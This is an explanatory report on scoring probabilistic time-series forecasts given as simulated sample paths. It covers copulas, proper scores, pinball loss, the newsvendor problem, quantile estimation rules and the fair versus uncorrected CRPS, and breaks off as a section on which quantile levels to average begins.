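# Evaluating probabilistic forecasts given as simulated sample paths: marginal scores, multivariate scores and pinball loss

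## Sample paths, marginal distributions and joint distributions

A probabilistic forecast gives a range of possible values for a future quantity and their probabilities, whereas a point forecast gives a single number. When a forecast covers a sequence of times, such as river levels for the coming week or hourly electricity load for tomorrow, many methods simulate a large number of possible futures, and the spread among these represents the uncertainty. Each simulated future is a *sample path*, which has one value for every time in the forecast period, in order.

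Take a bakery that needs to forecast its daily demand for bread over the next two weeks. One path is a list of 14 numbers, perhaps 212 loaves on Monday, 198 on Tuesday, 205 on Wednesday and so on to the second Sunday. Every other Sunday evening the bakery's software issues 1,000 such lists. Together they form the *ensemble*, and that Sunday evening is the *forecast origin*. A value's *horizon* is the number of steps it lies ahead of the origin, so the first Wednesday has horizon 3. (In machine learning "ensemble" often means a combination of several models. Here one model can produce the entire ensemble.)

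Many forecasts are not sample paths. In *Foundation Model Forecasts*, Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) surveyed time-series foundation models, which are large models trained once on many series and then applied to new ones. Two thirds of the models produced only single values or the parameters of a separate distribution at each horizon. Others produce quantiles, also separately for each horizon; the quantile at level τ is the value that the outcome falls below with probability τ. A line through the bakery's 14 daily medians is not a sample path, although it looks like one. Taking the median day by day smooths out the ups and downs that any actual fortnight would have.

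### How paths arise

Step-by-step simulation is the plainest method. The model supplies a distribution for tomorrow, the software draws one value from it, appends that value to the history as though it had happened, and repeats the procedure for the day after. This works because a distribution over whole futures always factors into one-step pieces:

p(y_1, …, y_H) = p(y_1) × p(y_2 | y_1) × … × p(y_H | y_1, …, y_{H−1}),

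with every factor also conditional on the observed history.

The blog post *When Quantiles Do Not Suffice, Use Sample Paths Instead* has a small example. A series follows a random walk: each value equals the previous one, plus a drift of 1, plus 5 times a random shock from a heavy-tailed distribution. The last observed value is 154. One simulated path then runs 166, 162, 158, 175 and ends at 184 after twelve steps, while another starts at 145, sinks to 135 and ends at 161. (The post simulates from the very process that generated the data, which its author admits is cheating. A real forecaster has to estimate the process.)

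The values along a path are correlated even though the shocks in this example are independent. The value at horizon 1 includes one shock, and the value at horizon 2 includes that same shock plus a new one, so for a random walk their correlation is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The threedx forecasting package's documentation on how to *define custom innovation functions* explains more generally that feeding each simulated value back into the model creates autocorrelation within a path, while separate paths stay independent of each other.

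Forecasters who don't want to assume a distribution for the shocks commonly draw them from the model's past errors, called residuals. The procedure in *Prediction intervals*, a section of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's forecasting textbook, is to compute the one-step forecast, add a randomly chosen past residual, treat the sum as a new observation, and repeat. This assumes that future errors will resemble past ones. Perez-Diaz and colleagues describe a quicker method, which adds resampled errors to a fixed set of point forecasts without feeding the results back into the model. But if this method draws the error for each horizon separately, Monday's error has no bearing on Tuesday's. How the errors are grouped matters just as much with several series. *Bootstrapped prediction interval estimation*, from Victoria's Economic Bulletin, draws the residuals for two related series from the same past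 date, which preserves the correlation between the series. Drawing a whole run of errors from one past forecast origin would do the same for the correlation between horizons.

Step-by-step simulation takes a lot of computation with large neural models, because every step of every path needs its own model evaluation. The bakery's 1,000 paths over 14 days would take 14,000 evaluations. Errors can also accumulate, since a poor early draw becomes part of the history for every later step. Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models*, call this "snowballing" and show simulated paths that suddenly grow exponentially although the series had been rising almost linearly.

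Generative models like those used for image synthesis draw the whole path at once instead of looping day by day. *PathFM* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a block of random noise with the same shape as the future, one noise value per horizon and variable. A neural network has learned a velocity field, a rule for how to change each number at each moment, and following this rule turns the noise into a finished path. Each draw of noise gives one path. The original model takes tens of network evaluations per path, and a faster version trained afterwards needs one or two. Diffusion models and latent-variable models also turn random noise into entire paths, using different methods.

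### The ensemble as a table

Let m be the number of paths, H the number of horizons, and x_h(i) the value of path i at horizon h. However the paths were generated, they form a table with m rows and H columns, which is 1,000 by 14 for the bakery.

Each column holds all the simulated values for one day. Column 3 holds 1,000 simulated values of Wednesday's demand, with no information about the Tuesday values that preceded them. It approximates the *marginal distribution* at horizon 3, which is the forecast distribution for that day alone. The share of entries at or below 200 estimates the probability that Wednesday's demand is 200 or less, and sorting the column gives its quantiles.

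The rows show how demand on different days is related. A busy Monday may tend to come before a busy Tuesday, or before a quiet one because customers have stocked up, and the table records this only through which Monday and Tuesday values share a row. Any question that spans several days has to be answered from the rows. To find the probability that two-week demand exceeds the flour in stock, the bakery adds up each row and finds the fraction of totals that exceed the stock. A number computed from a whole path, such as its total, its maximum or the first day it passes some threshold, is a *path functional*. In the blog post's example, a company wants a 50% interval for its costs over a full year. Summing each path over twelve months and taking the middle half of the sums gives 1,760 to 2,145. One can also keep only the rows that meet a condition, such as a high value at horizon 6, and look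 at the values that came before it.

A very small ensemble shows the layout, and later calculations will use it repeatedly. It has five paths over two horizons.

| | Horizon 1 | Horizon 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Path 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Path 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Path 3 | 11 | 12 |
| Path 4 | 13 | 15 |
| Path 5 | 18 | 20 |
| Outcome | 14 | 17 |

The marginal forecast at horizon 1 is the set 8, 10, 11, 13, 18, and at horizon 2 it is 9, 12, 12, 15, 20. The outcome lies between the fourth and fifth values in both columns. The rows show strong dependence between the horizons, because the lowest path at horizon 1 is also the lowest at horizon 2, and the same is true of the highest path.

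Reversing the second column and leaving the first alone gives the paths (8,20), (10,15), (11,12), (13,12) and (18,9). Each column still contains the same numbers, so both marginal forecasts are unchanged, but the totals now range from 23 to 28 instead of 17 to 38. *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of reshuffling into an experimental method. It fixes the values in every column and changes only the pairing, so any difference between two ensembles must come from the dependence.

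### Joint distributions and copulas

The *joint distribution* is the distribution of all the horizons together. Its distribution function gives the probability that every value lies at or below its own limit at the same time:

F(y_1, …, y_H) = P(Y_1 ≤ y_1, …, Y_H ≤ y_H).

A sample path is one draw from the joint distribution, and the table of paths approximates that distribution just as each column approximates a marginal. You can get a marginal from the joint distribution simply by reading one column. Recovering the joint distribution from the marginals requires more information, because many different joint distributions have the same marginals.

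The extra piece is a *copula*. Formally, a copula is a joint distribution function for variables that are each uniform between 0 and 1. Informally, it describes how the horizons move together after each value has been swapped for its probability level within its own horizon, so that units, spread and skew drop out and only the relative positions remain. Sklar's theorem, which Abe Sklar published in 1959, ties the pieces together: every joint distribution is a copula applied to its marginal distributions. In symbols,

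F(y_1, …, y_H) = C(F_1(y_1), …, F_H(y_H)),

where F_h is the marginal distribution function at horizon h and C is the copula. With continuous marginals there is only one such C.

Replacing each number in a table of paths with its rank within its column gives roughly the copula. In the five-path ensemble, each path has the same rank at both horizons, apart from the tie at 12.

The theorem also gives a forecaster a way to construct sample paths from a model that supplies only quantiles. The forecaster chooses a copula, draws a set of probability levels (u_1, …, u_H) from it, and at each horizon looks up the marginal quantile at level u_h. These quantiles form a sample path, and its marginals are correct whichever copula is used. The result is called a *completion* of the model's quantiles, and Yao and colleagues compare several. The independent completion draws a new level at every horizon,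 which tends to give jagged paths. The comonotone completion uses one level throughout, so a path that starts at its 90% quantile stays at the 90% quantile. Baron and colleagues use a Gaussian copula, which lies between these extremes and takes its levels from correlated normal variables. The correlation between two horizons k steps apart is ρ^k, and they estimate ρ from the correlation between successive values in the series' history.

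The Gaussian copula uses normal variables only to model the dependence, so the forecasts themselves need not be normal. All three completions are assumptions about the future, and the quantiles are equally consistent with each of them. A bakery that picks the wrong one can get its fortnightly total badly wrong even if every daily forecast is right.

### Scores that reward honest forecasts

A score takes a forecast distribution P and the outcome y and returns a number S(P, y). In this report, lower scores are better, but some classic papers treat scores as rewards, with higher values better.

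Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of rain and reports a probability p. If the penalty is the absolute difference between p and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none), an honest report of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Reporting certain rain has an expected penalty of only 0.30, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating. If the penalty is instead the squared difference, known as the Brier score, the expected penalty is 0.21 for the honest report and 0.30 for certain rain, and no report does better than 0.7. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Glenn Brier was the first, in 1950, to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

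The general condition concerns expected scores. Write S(P, Q) for the average penalty of forecast P when outcomes really come from distribution Q. The score is *proper* if

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q,

so that no forecast beats the truth on average. It is *strictly proper* if the two sides are equal only when P = Q, so that no other forecast even ties. The difference between the two matters a good deal for sample paths, because a score can be strictly proper for the distribution at one horizon and merely proper for the joint distribution, in which case forecasts with the wrong dependence may tie with the right one.

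The requirement that a score reward honest forecasts also applies to simulation models, even though they have no beliefs, because people use scores to choose between models and to train them. If a distorted forecast gets the best attainable score, selection and training will favour the distortion.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show how badly improper scores can mislead on real data. They took 16,015 two-day-ahead forecasts of sea-level pressure over the Pacific Northwest, each from an ensemble of five weather simulations. The ensembles were too narrow, with a typical spread of only 2.13 millibars when the typical error of the ensemble mean was 3.30. Gneiting and Raftery replaced each ensemble with a normal distribution with the same mean, multiplied its standard deviation by a factor r, and looked for the r that gave the best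 average score. Under four proper scores, the best r was between 1.62 and 2.41, which widened the forecasts. Under two improper scores, it was 0.05 and 0.02. One of these scores is the forecast density at the observed value, and the other is the forecast probability within one millibar of it. Using either would have made forecasts that were already overconfident nearly certain, even though both scores sound sensible. As in the rain example, a forecaster does best under such scores by putting all the probability on the most likely value.

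Propriety concerns average scores. A bad forecast can score well by luck on any single occasion, so evaluation compares scores averaged over many forecast origins. Waghmare and Ziegel note that two proper scores can rank a pair of imperfect forecasts differently however much data there is, and real forecasts are always imperfect. Propriety rules out scores that favour distortion, but the choice among proper scores depends on which errors matter.

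### Calibration and sharpness

A good score reflects both calibration and sharpness. *Calibration* means that events "declared to have probability p occur with relative frequency p" (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, 2004). If the bakery's 90% quantile for Wednesday is calibrated, demand stays below it on about nine Wednesdays in ten. *Sharpness* is how concentrated the forecast distribution is. It depends only on the forecast, so one can measure it before the outcome is known, for instance as the average width of the 90% intervals.

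A forecast needs to be both calibrated and sharp. One that puts all its probability on a single number is as sharp as possible and almost always wrong. A forecast can also be calibrated but not sharp, which is less obvious. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) illustrates this with a simulation. Each day has a mean μ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the outcome is normal with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows μ and issues that distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and issues the long-run distribution every day, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. Over 10,000 simulated days, both were calibrated in the ordinary sense, with outcomes spread evenly across the forecast quantiles. But the ideal forecaster's 90% interval is about 3.3 units wide, compared with about 4.7 for the climatological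 one, and only the ideal forecast changes from day to day.

Gneiting and colleagues therefore propose maximising sharpness subject to calibration, so that sharpness counts in a forecast's favour only once its probabilities are trustworthy. They conjectured that pursuing this aim is equivalent to seeking the ideal forecast. They deliberately stated the conjecture loosely, because calibration comes in several strengths and none of the three they define is sufficient alone. Proper scores measure calibration and sharpness together, which is convenient for ranking forecasts, but you cannot tell from a single score which of the two is at fault.

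A sample-path forecast can be calibrated at every horizon and still give wrong probabilities for events that involve two horizons together. The second running example isolates this problem. It has two horizons, and the true value at each is standard normal (mean 0, variance 1), with a correlation of 0.8 between them. One forecast gets both the distributions and the correlation right. The other gets the distribution at each horizon right but treats the two horizons as independent.

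Two independent standard normal draws, z_1 and z_2, are enough to simulate a path from either forecast. The correct forecast uses the path (z_1, 0.8 z_1 + 0.6 z_2), and the independent forecast uses (z_1, z_2). The weights 0.8 and 0.6 keep the variance at horizon 2 equal to 1, because 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. In Sklar's terms, the two forecasts have the same marginals but different copulas, so they are equally calibrated and equally sharp at each horizon. They differ only along the rows. Among paths that start at 1, the second value has mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.6 under the correct forecast, compared with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the independent forecast.

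## Pinball loss at a single horizon

Scoring a forecast at one horizon takes one column of the table of paths. The evaluator reads a quantile off that column and uses *pinball loss* to compare it with the outcome. For a quantile forecast q at level τ and an outcome y, the loss is

ρ_τ(q, y) = (τ − 1{y < q}) × (y − q),

where 1{y < q} equals 1 if the outcome falls below the forecast and 0 otherwise. If the outcome is at or above the forecast, the loss is τ × (y − q). If the outcome is below it, both factors are negative and the loss is (1 − τ) × (q − y).

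Suppose the bakery's 90% quantile for Wednesday is 220 loaves. Demand of 230 gives a loss of 0.9 × 10 = 9, while demand of 210 gives 0.1 × 10 = 1. A graph of the loss against demand is a V whose right arm is nine times as steep as its left. At level 0.5 the arms are equally steep, and the loss is half the absolute error.

Published formulas for the pinball loss differ in sign and scale, so it is worth testing one on a few numbers before using it. Perez-Diaz and colleagues give (τ − 1{y < q}) × (q − y), which is the negative of the loss, so a model trained to minimise it would push its forecasts towards infinity. The "quantile score" in the R package scoringutils, documented in *Scoring rules in scoringutils* (Bosse, 2026), is twice the loss defined here, so at level 0.5 it equals the absolute error. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, which accompanies the scoringrules package, omits the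 factor of two but still equates the level-0.5 case with the absolute error. With τ = 0.9 and q = 0, outcomes of 10 and −10 should give losses of 9 and 1, or 18 and 2 with the doubled version.

### Why the quantile has the lowest expected loss

Let F be the distribution function of the outcome, and raise the forecast q by a small amount δ. With probability 1 − F(q) the outcome lies above q. The shortfall then shrinks by δ and the loss falls by τδ. With probability F(q) the outcome lies below q, the overshoot grows by δ, and the loss rises by (1 − τ)δ. (Outcomes that land inside the strip between q and q + δ contribute only a term of order δ², if F is smooth.) The expected change is therefore

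(1 − τ)δ × F(q) − τδ × (1 − F(q)) = δ × (F(q) − τ).

The slope of the expected loss is F(q) − τ. Raising the forecast lowers the expected loss while F(q) is below τ and increases it once F(q) is above τ, so the minimum is at the τ-quantile, where F(q) = τ. F never decreases, so the slope can't turn negative again at higher q and there is no second minimum.

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, traces this result to 1960s books by Raiffa and Schlaifer and by Ferguson. In 1978, Koenker and Bassett used it to develop quantile regression, which estimates a quantile that depends on other variables by minimising the average pinball loss over past data. The result requires the outcome to have a finite mean, because otherwise the expected loss is infinite for every forecast.

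When a distribution function has flat stretches, more than one number can minimize the expected pinball loss. Suppose the five values at the first horizon of the small ensemble (8, 10, 11, 13, 18) each have probability 0.2. At level 0.9, the slope of the expected loss is −0.1 just below 18 and +0.1 just above, so only 18 minimizes it. At level 0.4, every number from 10 to 11 minimizes the expected loss, because F equals 0.4 between 10 and 11. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) defines the quantile as the whole interval in such cases.

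### The loss as a cost

The two slopes can represent the costs of having too little and too much stock. Say a bakery spends €0.40 to bake a loaf, sells it for €4.00, and can't sell leftovers the next day. Each loaf it is short loses €3.60 in margin, and each unsold loaf wastes €0.40, a ratio of nine to one. If the bakery bakes q loaves and customers want y, the mismatch costs 4 × ρ_0.9(q, y) euros, so the bakery minimises its expected cost by baking the 90% quantile of demand.

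This is the *newsvendor problem*, after a newspaper seller who has to choose in the morning how many copies to stock. In general,

τ = cost of one unit short / (cost of one unit short + cost of one unit over).

A plainer loaf that costs €1.00 and sells for €1.50 has τ = 0.5/1.5, or one third. If a disappointed customer costs the shop only the lost margin, the most profitable stock level is one at which it should expect to sell out two days in three. *Neural Multi-Quantile Forecasting for Optimal Inventory Management* (2021) justifies forecasting quantiles with the newsvendor result, and allows businesses to choose the level by rule of thumb if they don't know the demand distribution.

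Ehm and colleagues give a version of the argument that treats each threshold separately. A bettor stakes €0.40 on the outcome exceeding a threshold θ and gets back €4.00 if it does. The bet is worth taking exactly when the bettor's 90% quantile is above θ. Each loaf the bakery considers baking is a bet of this kind, since the 200th loaf sells only if demand exceeds 199. At each threshold, the bettor's regret is the difference between their result and that of someone who knew the outcome in advance. The sum of these regrets over all thresholds is four times the pinball loss.

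### From a column of paths to a loss

To compute the loss at horizon h, take column h of the table and sort its m values. Multiply τ by m, round up to a whole number, and read off the value in that position. This is the smallest value with at least a share τ of the paths at or below it. Then apply the loss formula. (Software should guard against rounding error here. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic 0.07 × 100 comes out very slightly above 7, and rounding up then gives 8.)

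For the first horizon of the five-path ensemble, the outcome is 14:

| Level | τ × 5, rounded up | Quantile | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 8 | 0.1 × (14 − 8) = 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 11 | 0.5 × (14 − 11) = 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 18 | 0.1 × (18 − 14) = 0.4 |

The median has the largest loss, although it is the closest of the three to the outcome. This doesn't make it the worst forecast, because even a perfect forecast has a larger expected loss in the middle of the distribution than towards the ends. If the outcome is standard normal, a perfect forecast's expected loss is about 0.40 at level 0.5 and 0.18 at levels 0.1 and 0.9. Losses at different levels are not comparable, so evaluators average over forecast origins with the level and horizon held fixed.

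The number taken from the column has to be the quantile at the level being scored, which at level 0.5 is the median. In the example, the column's mean of 12 would have scored 1.0 instead of 1.5, but only by luck. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset value with a very skewed distribution. A "statistician" who knew the process and always reported the true mean had an average absolute error of 0.97, while a "pessimist" who reported 0.05 every day scored 0.96. The expected absolute error is lowest at the median, which in this process is only 0.455 times the mean, and a forecaster who reported the median scored 0.86. An evaluator who scores each column's mean at level 0.5 may therefore rank a good model below a useless one.

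### Interpolation rules and extreme levels

The order-statistic rule above is only one way of estimating a quantile. Hyndman and Fan listed nine in 1996, and software packages still disagree on the default. According to SAS (2021), the statistics company, its own software averages two neighbouring values when τ × m is a whole number and otherwise follows the order-statistic rule, whereas R, NumPy and SciPy interpolate linearly between sorted values. The documentation of the programming language OpenD lists the constants for all nine rules, and from these one can rework the example. Each cell has the estimated quantile, followed by its loss:

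| Rule | Level 0.1 | Level 0.5 | Level 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order statistic | 8 (0.60) | 11 (1.50) | 18 (0.40) |
| Nearest observation | 8 (0.60) | 10 (2.00) | 13 (0.90) |
| Interpolation at position τm | 8 (0.60) | 10.5 (1.75) | 15.5 (0.15) |
| Linear interpolation (NumPy default) | 8.8 (0.52) | 11 (1.50) | 16 (0.20) |

With the same paths and the same outcome, the loss at level 0.9 varies by a factor of six across the quantile rules. This happens because the gap between 13 and 18 is wide, so the rules can give very different estimates, and because the outcome falls inside that gap. The low losses from interpolation are not evidence that it is the better rule. If the outcome had been 20, the linear estimate of 16 would have had a loss of 3.6, and the order statistic a loss of only 1.8.

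According to SAS, the rules for computing a sample quantile tend to agree once there are about 100 values. This is more accurate for the middle of the distribution than for the tails. At level 0.99 with 100 paths, the order-statistic rule picks the second-largest value, while some of the other rules in effect pick the largest. A comparison between models should use the same rule for all of them.

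Extreme quantile levels are hard to estimate mainly because few paths fall in the tails. Suppose the model is perfect, so that the outcome and the five paths all come from the same distribution. The outcome is then equally likely to fall into any of the six gaps around and between the sorted paths. It therefore falls below the largest path only five times in six, or 83% of the time, and no estimate within the range of the paths can do better. The largest path would reach 90% with nine paths and 99% with 99 paths.

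Quantiles estimated from larger ensembles are still noisy. With 1,000 paths from a standard normal distribution, the standard error of the estimated quantile is about 0.04 at level 0.5, 0.05 at 0.9, 0.12 at 0.99 and 0.30 at 0.999. Heavy-tailed distributions give larger errors at extreme levels. Perez-Diaz and colleagues point out that one can draw more paths when a task needs them, without retraining the model. This doesn't help a model that outputs only the quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9, and they consider retraining such a model more reliable than extrapolating.

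### What one level reveals

Forecasting a quantile too high or too low raises the expected loss. Ehm and colleagues prove a somewhat stronger property, *order sensitivity*: moving the forecast further from the true quantile in the same direction never lowers the expected loss. Errors of equal size in opposite directions can raise the expected loss by different amounts. If the outcome is standard normal, the true 90% quantile is 1.28 and its expected loss is 0.176. The expected loss is 0.202 for a forecast half a unit too low and 0.193 for one that is half a unit too high.

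The loss also reflects sharpness. The ideal and climatological forecasters from the previous section are both calibrated, but at level 0.9 the ideal forecaster's expected loss is 0.176 and the climatological forecaster's is 0.248, because the climatological distribution is wider and its errors are typically larger.

What an average loss doesn't reveal is the cause of a bad score. Suppose outcomes are standard normal, and one forecast is shifted, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, while another is too wide, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.39. Both put the 90% quantile at 1.78, so at that level they have the same loss on every single occasion. Other levels separate them:

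| Level | Expected loss, perfect forecast | Shifted forecast | Too-wide forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.176 | 0.202 | 0.193 |
| 0.5 | 0.399 | 0.448 | 0.399 |
| 0.9 | 0.176 | 0.193 | 0.193 |

In practice nobody knows the column for the perfect forecast, so a loss of 0.193 could equally come from a perfect forecast of a slightly more variable series. A useful companion is the share of outcomes that fall below the forecast quantile, which *Neural Multi-Quantile Forecasting for Optimal Inventory Management* recommends as a calibration check and Bosse lists as a separate metric. At level 0.9 the share is 96% for both faulty forecasts. At level 0.1 it is 22% for the shifted forecast and 4% for the too-wide one, which shows which way each is wrong. (There are also ways of splitting the loss itself into calibration and other parts.)

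Pinball loss is one of many scores whose expected value is lowest at the quantile. Gneiting gives the general form, (1{y ≤ q} − τ) × (g(q) − g(y)), where g is any increasing function; pinball loss has g(x) = x. With g(x) = log x, the score depends on the ratio of q to y, which helps if some products sell ten units a day and others ten thousand. As with proper scores in general, the choice of g can change the ranking of imperfect forecasts. Ehm and colleagues suggest plotting each forecast's average regret from the betting example against the threshold θ. A forecast whose curve is never above another's is at least as good under every score of this form.

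The loss at a single level also evaluates only one quantile of the forecast distribution. If the five values at horizon 1 were −50, 0, 5, 12 and 18, the loss at level 0.9 would still be 0.4, because the order-statistic rule uses only the largest value at this level. The loss at one level is a proper score for the distribution but not a strictly proper one, as defined in the previous section.

The sum of the losses at levels 0.1 and 0.9, multiplied by 10, is the *interval score* of the 80% interval. It equals the width of the interval plus a penalty of 10 for every unit by which the outcome misses it. In the example, the losses of 0.6 and 0.4 give a score of 10, which is the width of the interval from 8 to 18, since the outcome fell inside. Adding more levels evaluates more of the distribution, and the average loss over all levels is proportional to the continuous ranked probability score.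 The common grid from 0.1 to 0.9 doesn't evaluate how the forecast spreads its probability above the 90% quantile, where one outcome in ten should fall. Two forecasts with the same quantiles on the grid get the same losses even if one puts its top 10% of probability just above the 90% quantile and the other puts it far above. That difference matters a lot to someone setting aside money for the worst day in a hundred.

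## Averaging pinball loss into the continuous ranked probability score

The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) evaluates the whole forecast distribution at a horizon, by integrating the pinball loss over every level between 0 and 1 and doubling the result:

CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫ ρ_τ(Q(τ), y) dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1,

where F is the forecast's distribution function and Q(τ) is its τ-quantile. Because of the doubling, a forecast that consists of a single number scores its absolute error. If every quantile is 12 loaves and the outcome is 14, the loss at level τ is 2τ, which integrates to 1, and the CRPS is 2 loaves. One can therefore compare probabilistic and single-valued forecasts on the same scale, in the units of the outcome.

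Matheson and Winkler introduced the CRPS in 1976 as a distance between distribution functions. *Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Implicit Quantile Networks* (2021) credits the quantile-loss form to Laio and Tamea, who published it in 2007.

### Three forms of one score

To get from the quantile form to the older one, split the integral at F(y), the level at which the outcome itself sits, as *TabICLv2* (2026) does:

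CRPS = ∫ 2τ (y − Q(τ)) dτ over levels below F(y), plus ∫ 2(1 − τ)(Q(τ) − y) dτ over levels above it.

For a level below F(y), the gap y − Q(τ) is the length of a stretch of thresholds running from the quantile up to the outcome. Now fix one threshold z below the outcome and ask which levels have a stretch that covers it. They are the levels from 0 to F(z), and the integral of 2τ over them is F(z)². By the same argument, a threshold above the outcome collects (1 − F(z))². Adding up over all thresholds gives

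CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

At each threshold z, the forecast gives a probability F(z) that the outcome will be z or less. The Brier score for that event is the squared difference between F(z) and 1 if the event happens, or 0 if it doesn't. The CRPS is the integral of this Brier score over all z.

This form also shows why the CRPS is strictly proper. If outcomes come from a distribution G, the expected score of F exceeds that of G by ∫ (F(z) − G(z))² dz, which is zero only if F = G. The outcome needs a finite mean, as it did for pinball loss.

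The form that suits sample paths best uses only distances:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The distance between two numbers is the length of the stretch of thresholds that separates them. A threshold z below the outcome separates X from the outcome with probability F(z), and separates X from X′ with probability 2F(z)(1 − F(z)). Taking half of the latter from the former leaves F(z)², as before, and above the outcome the same subtraction leaves (1 − F(z))². The energy score, which a later section covers, is this formula with distances between whole paths.

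On the first horizon of the five-path ensemble (8, 10, 11, 13 and 18, with an outcome of 14), the average distance from a path to the outcome is 18/5 = 3.6. The distances between the ten pairs of different paths add up to 46. The average over all 25 ordered pairs, which counts each of those distances twice and includes five zeros for paths paired with themselves, is 92/25 = 3.68. The CRPS is the first average minus half the second, 3.6 − 1.84 = 1.76.

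Calculating the score from quantiles must give the same result. Each of the five sorted paths is the quantile for a fifth of all levels. The value 8 is the quantile up to level 0.2, 10 is the quantile from 0.2 to 0.4, and so on. Within each fifth, the quantile is constant and the pinball loss is linear in the level, so the average loss is the loss at the midpoint.

| Sorted path | Midpoint level | Pinball loss |
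|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 11 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 13 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 18 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The pinball losses average 0.88, and doubling that gives 1.76 again. For m paths, the midpoint levels are (i − ½)/m. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2018), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, use an equivalent formula in their R software because it is much faster than the distance formula. With 1,000 paths, the distance formula requires computing a million differences, while the quantile formula requires only one sort.

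### Finite ensembles and the fair CRPS

The self-pairs in the distance calculation cause a bias. Suppose the m paths are independent draws from some distribution F, and the evaluator wants to know how good F is. The average distance to the outcome is right on average. The average distance between paths is too small, because m of the m² pairs have distance zero by construction, which shrinks it by a factor of 1 − 1/m. The expected score of the ensemble therefore exceeds the expected score of F by

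E|X − X′| / (2m).

For a perfect forecast, the outcome is another draw from F, so the expected CRPS of F is ½ E|X − X′|, and the expected CRPS of an ensemble of m paths is 1 + 1/m times that. If F is standard normal, the expected CRPS of F is 0.564, and ensembles average 0.677 with five paths, 0.621 with ten and 0.570 with a hundred. A hundred-path ensemble therefore scores about 8% better on average than a ten-path ensemble from the same model.

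The remedy is to divide the sum of distances by m(m − 1) instead of m², which leaves the self-pairs out of the average. Ferro and colleagues proposed this adjustment in 2008, and in 2014 Ferro set out the general idea of a *fair* score, which rewards paths for behaving like draws from the same distribution as the outcome. In the example, the average distance between different paths is 92/20 = 4.6, so the fair CRPS is 3.6 − 2.3 = 1.30.

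The penalty that the uncorrected CRPS adds for a finite number of paths is proportional to the spread of the forecast, so a narrower forecast has a smaller penalty even when every model issues the same number of paths. The uncorrected score therefore rewards overconfidence (Roberts, 2026, *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*). Suppose outcomes are standard normal and paths are drawn from a normal distribution with an adjustable standard deviation. With five paths, the uncorrected score is best on average at a standard deviation of 0.69, where it is 0.658, compared with 0.677 at the correct value of 1. The best standard deviation is 0.83 with ten paths and 0.96 with 50. The fair score is best on average at 1 for any number of paths.

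This doesn't contradict strict propriety, because the uncorrected score evaluates the five-step function built from the sample. A step function built from five random draws approximates a normal distribution poorly, and moving the five values closer together makes it a somewhat better forecast.

The fair score has a weakness of its own, which is that it requires independent paths. Many methods space their paths out deliberately. *Improving sub-seasonal wind-speed forecasts in Europe with a non-linear model* (2024) compares a 10-member ensemble with a 200-member one by replacing the 200 with 10 of their quantiles, a choice that minimises the CRPS. The effect of spacing is large in small ensembles. For a perfect standard normal forecast with five paths, the expected scores are:

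| How the five paths arise | Uncorrected CRPS | Fair CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 0.677 | 0.564 |
| Quantiles at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.578 | 0.455 |

The true value is 0.564. Applying the fair formula to the quantiles gives a better score than any forecast can truly achieve, because the formula corrects for sampling noise that the quantiles don't have.

Roberts shows that this can harm a model during training. In one experiment, he trained a neural network to correct temperature forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts by minimising the fair CRPS of nine-member ensembles. The network adjusts each ensemble member after taking the others into account. Its fair score was slightly better than that of a rival network that processes each member alone, but its ensemble spread was about 20% larger than its typical error. The advantage also disappeared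 with more members. After Roberts removed the average seasonal pattern, the nine-member results seemed to improve on the original forecasts in weeks two to six, but the hundred-member results were worse than the originals. The rival network gave nearly the same results at both sizes.

Whether to apply the correction depends on what one wants to evaluate. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) explains, for a different score, that a correction is useful for judging the model behind a small test ensemble or tuning its parameters, but not for judging the forecast that users will receive. Yao and colleagues train their path generator with the fair CRPS on eight independent paths, then score its finished ensembles without the correction. The 32 paths in a finished ensemble are not independent, because the method spaces out the random noise behind them, and they score almost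 as well as 256 independent paths.

*WeatherNext 3* (2026), on a global weather model, also reports the uncorrected score, because the model's ensemble members are not independent and users receive a finite ensemble. It calls the difference between the uncorrected and fair scores small at around 50 members, where the formula above gives 2% for a perfect forecast. The correction matters even less when comparing ensembles of equal size. In *Generative Atmospheric Super-Resolution from Heterogeneous In Situ Observations through Composable Interfaces* (2026), adding more types of observation lowered the CRPS by 10% on average, and switching to the fair version changed the reported improvements by at most 0.10 percentage points.

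### Which levels to average

Many models output a fixed list of quantiles, so the evaluator can only average pinball loss over those levels. The Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2014 used 99 levels, from 0.01 to 0.99. Most current benchmarks for time-series models use nine, from 0.1 to 0.9.

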